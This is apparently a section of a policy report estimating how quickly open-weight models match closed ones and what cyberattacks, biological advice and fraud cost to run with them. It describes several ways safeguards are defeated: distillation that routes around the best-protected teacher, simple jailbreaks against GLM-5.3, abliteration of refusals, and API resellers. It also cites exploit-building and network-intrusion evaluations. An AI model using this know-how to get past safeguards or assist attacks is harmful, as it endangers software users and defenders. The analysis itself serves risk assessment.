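Few researchers have measured directly whether dangerous abilities survive copying. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this in only one hazardous area of chemistry. Training an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's answers closed about 40 percent of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The share rose with the safeguarded model's ability and the amount of training data. The study compared what models can do and did not measure how much the copy would help a novice in a laboratory.

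Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It says this happens because copying improves general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. Anthropic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in stricter action against copiers, but the chemistry result is consistent with its claim. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities, so a copier that wants safeguards has to add its own.

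Safeguards on the teacher can still limit what a copier gets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu set out to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. It began with Fable but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff judged easier to exploit. A copier can choose the least protected of several strong teachers, so one company's precautions may only send it to another company's model.

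According to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. But Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview, so Zhipu probably did not learn these skills from it. They may have come from copying weaker models, from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning or from a general improvement in its models, and nobody outside the company can yet say how much each contributed.

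## Open-weight releases and how far they trail closed models

In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.3. After that, it hardly mattered to other users where the model's cyber skills had come from. Cheaper training gradually increases the number of developers who can build a model with such skills, whereas releasing the weights cuts the cost of obtaining one for everyone at once.

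A release is also permanent, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier, and the company credits all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic practice tasks. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried something similar with the published weights of GLM-5.2.

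### One willing developer is enough

A level of ability becomes free to download once a single developer has reached it and chosen to publish. Let t_i be the date when developer i reaches the level, and d_i the time that developer then waits before publishing, which is infinite for a developer that never does. The release date is the smallest sum across all developers:

T = min (t_i + d_i)

Cheaper training brings each t_i forward and adds developers to the list. T depends only on the quickest willing developer, so if one company publishes promptly, the caution of the others does not delay T.

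Suppose that each developer able to reach some level of capability has a 20 percent chance of publishing its model's weights and decides independently. The chance that at least one of n developers publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^n, which is 20 percent for one developer, 67 percent for five and 89 percent for ten. Real decisions are not independent, since a government can forbid all its developers to publish. Even so, a level that only two cautious companies can reach may stay closed for a long time, while a level that ten companies can reach probably will not.

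Followers can often reach a given level of capability with far less compute than the company that got there first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, an eleventh as much, for its open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation, the two final runs would cost about $145 million and $13 million. The final run is only part of what each company spent, but many more companies can raise $13 million than $145 million.

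### How analysts measure the lag

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. It reported an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Most of the apparent drop in 2025 comes from a change in method. The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, and a one-year lag throughout 2023 and 2024 would have pushed that average above eight months.

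Epoch AI's May estimate is the average of the daily lags from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released by then and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time from that date to the day being measured.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as a significant difference between models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When it required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

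Neither rule is clearly right. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.94, and GPT-5 scored 150.00. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind on its release day, because GPT-5 had come out the previous August. A score a tenth of a point higher would have cut the gap to less than five months, because the next closed model to pull ahead in Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November. The lenient rule avoids such jumps, but it resolves all uncertainty in the open model's favor. A model with few test results has a very uncertain score, so it can count as level with a closed model that is actually well ahead.

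The average gap was about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 for the later figure. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between the two reports. The change from a three-month lag to a four-month lag is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

The date of the measurement matters too, because open models improve in steps. The lag grows by a day every day until a new record-setting open model shortens it. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 at 160 points on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). That is a lag of six to seven months, which Barry also reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, when the same comparison would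 have given four to five months. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

### What the American government's tests show

CAISI measures the lag with its own tests and a statistical method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

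CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, with a separate fit for cyber tasks. It then rescales θ so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would take a model from solving half the tasks of a given difficulty to solving 91 percent of them.

On this scale, GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, was comparable overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of just over four months. The apparent gap to the best closed models varies widely between individual tests.

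| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |

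GLM-5.2 looks almost equal to the others on the science and mathematics tests because every model is near the maximum score. The large gaps appear on harder, newer tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes one of its flaws, and has to build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw. A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches across 41 flaws, and the milestones range from crashing the software to running code of its own choice.

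CAISI wrote PortBench, a software test, and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on it. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI likewise says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. An index built from public tests will therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

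| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average for 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
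| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders have tested. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI's index omits models without enough public test results. The best open model therefore trails the best closed model, released or not, by more than the published lags.

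*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, gives some idea of how much larger the gap is when counted from the end of training. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and about six months after the assumed end of Mythos's training.

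Those extra months give the leading companies longer to use a given ability for defence, though they don't delay the point at which the public can download a model with that ability. Anthropic used the time this way with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Keeping a strong model private does not help defenders unless the company uses the time for defence.

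### Whether open models are catching up

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras and give each its own set of benchmarks, because older tests become too easy to show differences between models. Within an era, the best result on each test counts as 100, and a model's score is its average across the tests. They then measure how long an open model takes to match the closed model that began the era.

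Llama 2 70B, the first open model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo on this measure. DeepSeek's first R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1 models, and an updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025. More recently, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released.

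| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between closed releases in that era | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
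| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.7 |

The last column divides the time open developers took to match each model by the average interval between the leading companies' releases. Open developers now match a given model much sooner than they did in 2023, but the leaders also release new models about four times as often. Open models are therefore as many releases behind as ever, or slightly more. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the gap in points has hardly changed. Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may even be widening, although saying so does not help promote his company's models.

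The halving also depends on which closed models the analysts start from. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May. That took about seven months, while matching GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same era took 17. A trend from three starting points that the analysts chose themselves is weak evidence that the next gap will close in two or three months. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work.

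For dangerous abilities, the time open models take to match a particular closed model is more useful to know than how far they trail the newest one. A hospital with outdated software is at risk once attackers can download a model that can break into it, even if the newest closed model is much better by then. Based on evidence from 2026, defenders have about four to seven months between a closed model showing a cyber ability and an open model matching it. AISI's measurements suggest that this period has become shorter, since earlier open models took six to ten months.

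### Downloading a model and running it

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The largest open models have since grown a great deal. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, while a top consumer card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 50 billion at most.

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, but users can round it to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which loses some accuracy. The loss at 8 bits is small, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 that way, as Z.ai itself seems to do, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. The estimates in the next table add a fifth for the memory a model uses while running.

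| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 42 GB | 21 GB | One consumer graphics card, at 4 bits |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 840 GB | 420 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 3,360 GB | 1,680 GB | Two or three such servers |

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128. GLM-5.3 may need less than the table shows, because eWeek gives its size as 700 billion parameters but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 320 billion. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3 would need 53 consumer cards, which would cost more than $100,000 at $2,000 each, not counting the computers to hold them. Someone with only a few questions could instead load the model into the ordinary memory of a large server, but each answer would take a long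 time.

Renting the hardware is far cheaper than buying it. At $2 per chip-hour, a server that can run GLM-5.3 costs $16 an hour, and the servers for Kimi K3 cost $32 to $48. A person with $10,000 could run GLM-5.3 continuously for about 26 days, or Kimi K3 for 9 to 13 days. The 2026 chip shortage has probably pushed prices above $2, which would shorten those times. CAISI used cloud servers to test GLM-5.2. Many users instead pay a hosting company by the token. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

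Epoch AI's finding about consumer cards still held in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B, released in February 2026, fits on one card when quantized to 4 bits. Its hosted version scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (142.8) and o3 from April 2025 (147.3). That puts it about ten months behind the frontier. Willison's comparison of Qwen 3.8 27B with DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that later small models are also keeping up.

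Because the largest models have grown, the lag now depends on the hardware a person can use. People who can rent a server get access to an ability about four to seven months after a closed model first shows it, while people with only a single graphics card of their own wait about ten months. The ten-month figure comes from general benchmarks and may be too short for cyberattack skills, which could be harder for small models to learn.

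### Publishing is a choice

Meta used to be the best-known publisher of large models, and it released the weights of every main Llama model up to Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the general index, while Kimi K2.6, the best open model released that month, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the best open model would have been about two months behind the frontier under the strict rule, instead of at least five. Meta's decision therefore lengthened the lag by about three months, with no change in the cost of training.

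Alibaba has published the weights of many of its smaller models, including Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but two months later it offered Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, only through its API. By April 2026 it was also selling the mid-sized Qwen 3.6 Plus only through the API. OpenAI chose how far its open model would trail its closed one. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored 150.0.

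Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its earlier models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave access only to trusted partners when it announced the model on August 14, 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and security hardening. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for vulnerabilities. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with cyber skills close to the best available. Z.ai released the weights anyway, under a licence that allows almost any use.

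The two-week head start was short compared with the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's announcement, and the hardening achieved little. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger safeguards would not have lasted long, because users can edit an open model's weights to suppress its refusals, a method CAISI calls abliteration.

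Supporters of open-weight releases argue that defenders need these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

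GLM-5.3 is a partial test of how much harm a sudden increase in access does. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 had passed the same threshold of ability and that there was little public sign of new damage more than a month after its release, so a leak of Mythos would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". After Lambert made that claim, a wave of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in widely used software, and people in the field named the wave Black October.

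Lambert still mostly holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes that software companies will have to make. The remaining argument for that view is that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with an exploit for the Firefox browser, for instance, still has to set up a website that uses it and get people to visit. The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders also find and report vulnerabilities in their own code, and they can use closed models as well as open ones.

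## What harmful tasks cost to run

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker who uses the model pays for little except running it. Whether that cost keeps the attacker out depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the price of trying. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, one success costs on average

c ÷ p

An attempt that costs $50 and works one time in ten costs $500 per success on average. If attempts never work, no budget is big enough, and the attacker has to wait for a better model. If a success costs a few hundred dollars, almost anyone can pay for one, though someone who needs thousands may run out of money. A criminal who works for profit also gives up when a success costs more than it earns.

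### Lag and price on the same models

AISI's July 2026 study measured both ability and running cost on the same models, comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in web software. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

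At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both gaps are shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for most of 2025.

AISI also gave each model ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at cyberattack even when new. AISI has only a few of these networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence about the lag than the narrow tasks.

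The costs in the next table are based on the developers' list prices. The figures for narrow tasks cover only the tasks that both models in the pair solved on every attempt.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Narrow task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |
| Network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 |
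| Network run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |

Outsiders had to wait out the lag before they could use an ability, and the price then limited how much they could do with it. GLM-5.2 mattered mainly because it ended the wait for people whom Anthropic would not serve. Anthropic's existing customers could save only about $9 a task by switching, and a $9 difference deters hardly anyone who wants to commit a serious crime.

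A person can afford far more narrow tasks on DeepSeek V4-Pro than on Opus 4.5. With $10,000, someone could pay for about 35,000 on DeepSeek's model, compared with 800 on Opus 4.5. The low price helped much less on the network. The same budget pays for about 8,400 network runs, but repeating them adds nothing if the model gets stuck at the same place every time.

The price comparison covers only tasks that both models always solved, so it leaves out the hard tasks on which a cheap model may need many attempts. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies but estimated their cost from the developers' prices, so a real bill could differ. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their scores may slightly understate what they can do.

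### When more money does not help

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the network with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or could not keep a long plan going. Either way, spending more on the same model might not have got it further.

Kimi K3, the largest open model of the summer, had a similar limit. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it reached the top milestone, running code of its own choice, on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on about 20.

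Closed models passed through the same stage a little earlier. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the network. In April, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. At that success rate, an attacker would need an average of 3.3 attempts to succeed and would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten. A model that fails most of the time can therefore still be cheap to use if nobody notices the failures, but on a real network each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker and lock them out.

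A larger budget sometimes lets an agent solve harder tasks. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes how difficult a task it can solve, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. A test that stops at $85 may therefore understate what an attacker with $850 could do. But no budget that testers have tried has been enough for some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, called Elite.

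### What an exploit costs

Writing an exploit for major software is harder than most of AISI's narrow tasks and used to require specialists. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built six Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each. The six Firefox versions came out between September 17 and October 26, and for each one the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public at release. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies that provided access to the model, including Z.ai, refused or stopped the work.

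The $1,000 is only the running cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six exploits, that is about $17,000 each. If the same set-up produced another 100 exploits at $1,000 apiece, the average would fall to about $1,900. The set-up is therefore like an acquisition cost, which a group pays once and recovers through repeated use. A criminal might spend less, because some of Epoch AI's money went on research questions, or more, because few criminals know as much about getting good work out of models. If anyone shares a working set-up, other people can use it without paying to develop it.

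With the same model and budget it used for Firefox, around $100,000, Epoch AI also attempted similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might have produced a different result, which is a reason to treat Chrome's safety as temporary. For now, a cost per exploit can be calculated for Firefox but not for Chrome.

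The same pattern appears with closed models on Windows. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. Attackers use such flaws against people who have not yet installed the fix. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 came close several times but completed none. Someone with access only to Opus 4.8 could not have bought an exploit for $2,000, or for several times that amount if the failures had the same cause each time.

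Xiao and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on this kind of attack is now a few thousand dollars and API access. In June, API access was much harder for most people to get than the money. Two months later, GLM-5.3 removed that obstacle for at least some software. As Lambert pointed out, an exploit is only one part of an attack, and $1,000 or $2,000 would not cover the other parts.

### Breaking into a hardened network

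AISI planted a weak route in its earlier 32-step network for the models to find. Its harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and expected it to remain challenging for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the costs.

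| Model | Result | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

The best run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. Within five months of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the task went from impossible, at least with the time and tokens AISI allowed, to possible at that price. The price fell by a factor of 2.6 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but that changes little for an attacker with one target, because anyone who could profit from breaking into a company could already have paid $429.

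Several features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated security controls but no team to respond to alarms. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so in effect they started with a foothold inside. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which gave them less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

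For a member of the public, OpenAI's safeguards and customer vetting are a bigger obstacle than the $168 cost. For someone with unrestricted access, the main obstacle is probably an attentive security team, which Zero Energy did not test. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

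### Compared with hiring an expert

A human expert would need 20 hours to complete AISI's 32-step network, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. An $85 run on Opus 4.6 costs about 4 percent as much, but the model finished only half the steps on average.

The comparison is cleaner for work that a model completes. At $100 an hour, the $1,000 spent running GLM-5.3 to produce a Firefox exploit would pay an expert for ten hours, and the $2,000 for a Windows exploit would pay for twenty. According to Xiao and colleagues, software companies plan their updates on the assumption that turning a published fix into an exploit takes weeks of expert work. One 40-hour week would cost $4,000. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit, although they may have spent much less than a month working on each.

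Zero Energy has no human completion time for comparison. Thesis9 points out that the five months some reports contrasted with the model's five hours were the time AISI spent building the test. At $100 an hour, $168 buys about one hour and 40 minutes of an expert's time, and an expert would be unlikely to break into a hardened network that quickly.

These savings are large, perhaps two to twenty times, but a well-funded group could always afford an expert's fee. It often couldn't find an expert, because few people can write a browser exploit and most of them have well-paid, legitimate jobs. A criminal group that can run a model capable of this work no longer has to find, trust and keep such a person, and it can run fifty copies on the same day.

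### Attacks on many targets

A group that wants to try thousands of organisations and rob whichever it can get into has to pay for every attempt, so the next table multiplies three of the prices above by the number of targets. The table doesn't show how many attempts would succeed, which would vary because the models differ in ability.

| Price per attempt | 1 target | 1,000 targets | 100,000 targets |
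|---|---|---|---|
| $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $168 | $168,000 | $16.8 million |
| $46 (GLM-5.2) | $46 | $46,000 | $4.6 million |
| $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | $1.19 | $1,190 | $119,000 |

With a cheap model, an individual can afford an attack campaign that would otherwise need the budget of a large criminal group. The cheap model is less capable, but many organisations have weaknesses that take little skill to exploit.

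Reports of real attacks fit this picture better than that of a lone amateur with a brilliant exploit. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC warning in November of a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency said attackers' costs were falling, largely because ready-made attack software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and ran cheaply at scale, but they gave a typical attacker no ability they couldn't already get.

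Someone banned from a closed model can sometimes buy access again through a reseller, so a ban raises the price of access without always shutting them out. The NCSC does not say how much of the increase came from resold access and how much from open models. It also notes that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Money limits how many organisations these attackers can target, but the number they get into depends mostly on how many have neglected basic security.

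### Biology: a few answers and a laboratory

A person planning a biological attack would use a model mainly for advice, which takes few tokens. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, which cost $100 at $10 per million. Even someone who had the model comment on each day's work, using a million tokens a day for a year, would pay only $3,650. Equipment and materials would cost far more, so a tenfold fall in the price of inference would barely change who could try.

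Models already give good advice, at least in tests. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and models about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities right, and OpenAI's o3 got 44 percent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of those with models reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

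Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core tasks, against 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group.

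With so few successes in either group, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the models may have helped quite a lot or slightly hindered. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. It is good evidence that most novices failed a year and a half ago with free access to the best advice available, but weaker evidence about novices today.

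The price of tokens was not the obstacle for the participants, and it would not have been for Aum Shinrikyo either. A real attacker would also face the difficulty of getting regulated materials without attracting attention. A model's developer can add another obstacle by making the model refuse. Refusal may matter more in biology than in cyberattacks because a single person might need only a few dangerous answers.

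Open-weight models need safeguards that survive publication. One is to remove hazardous data before training, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this method left open-weight protein models without the dangerous abilities and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further on the missing data. An attacker would need the data, skill and computing to do this only once, and would then have the ability permanently. That is an acquisition cost, although a small one compared with training a model from scratch.

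Developers of specialised biological tools can restrict who may use them. A second AISI study, published the same day, tested whether coding agents can rebuild such a tool from limited published information. If an agent can do this, the cost of acquiring a restricted tool becomes the running cost of the tokens needed to rebuild it, much as with distillation. This is the one place in biology where cheaper inference could matter a good deal, and it would matter most to people already trained to use the tool.

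### Fraud and influence campaigns

Writing messages for fraud and propaganda doesn't take a strong model. Small open-weight models that write fluently have been free for years, so neither the cost of training nor the wait for a release keeps anyone out. The remaining constraint is that each message must earn more than it costs, and the earnings can be tiny.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, secretly followed an advertising campaign for a fake online pharmacy. The spammers sent almost 350 million emails, which led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. The emails were copies of a few templates, so the text cost almost nothing to write. If a model had written a separate 500-token message for each email, it would have generated about 175 billion tokens.

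| Price per million tokens | Model at that price | Cost of 350 million personal messages |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | GPT-3, November 2021 | $10.5 million |
| $0.12 | Phi 4, December 2024 | $21,000 |

In 2021, using a model to write personal messages for the campaign would have been far too expensive. By the end of 2024, the text would have cost about eight times what the campaign earned, so personal messages would have had to bring in eight times as many buyers to cover their cost. If the price of that level of writing has since fallen 5× a year, at the slow end of the estimates for the cheapest models, the text would now cost less than $1,000, and that fall could decide whether the crime is worth committing.

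Hardware also limits volume. At 5,000 tokens a second, a generous assumption for a home graphics card, one card would take about 400 days to write the 350 million messages. A fraudster with 50 cards could do it in about eight days.

Better messages bring in more victims. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received ordinary junk mail, 12 percent clicked on the link, compared with 54 percent for emails written by human experts and 54 percent for emails that a model researched and wrote without help. These rates would be lower in real attacks, because the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study and not everyone who clicks goes on to pay. The more informative result is that the model matched the experts, because an expert has to be paid for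 every email.

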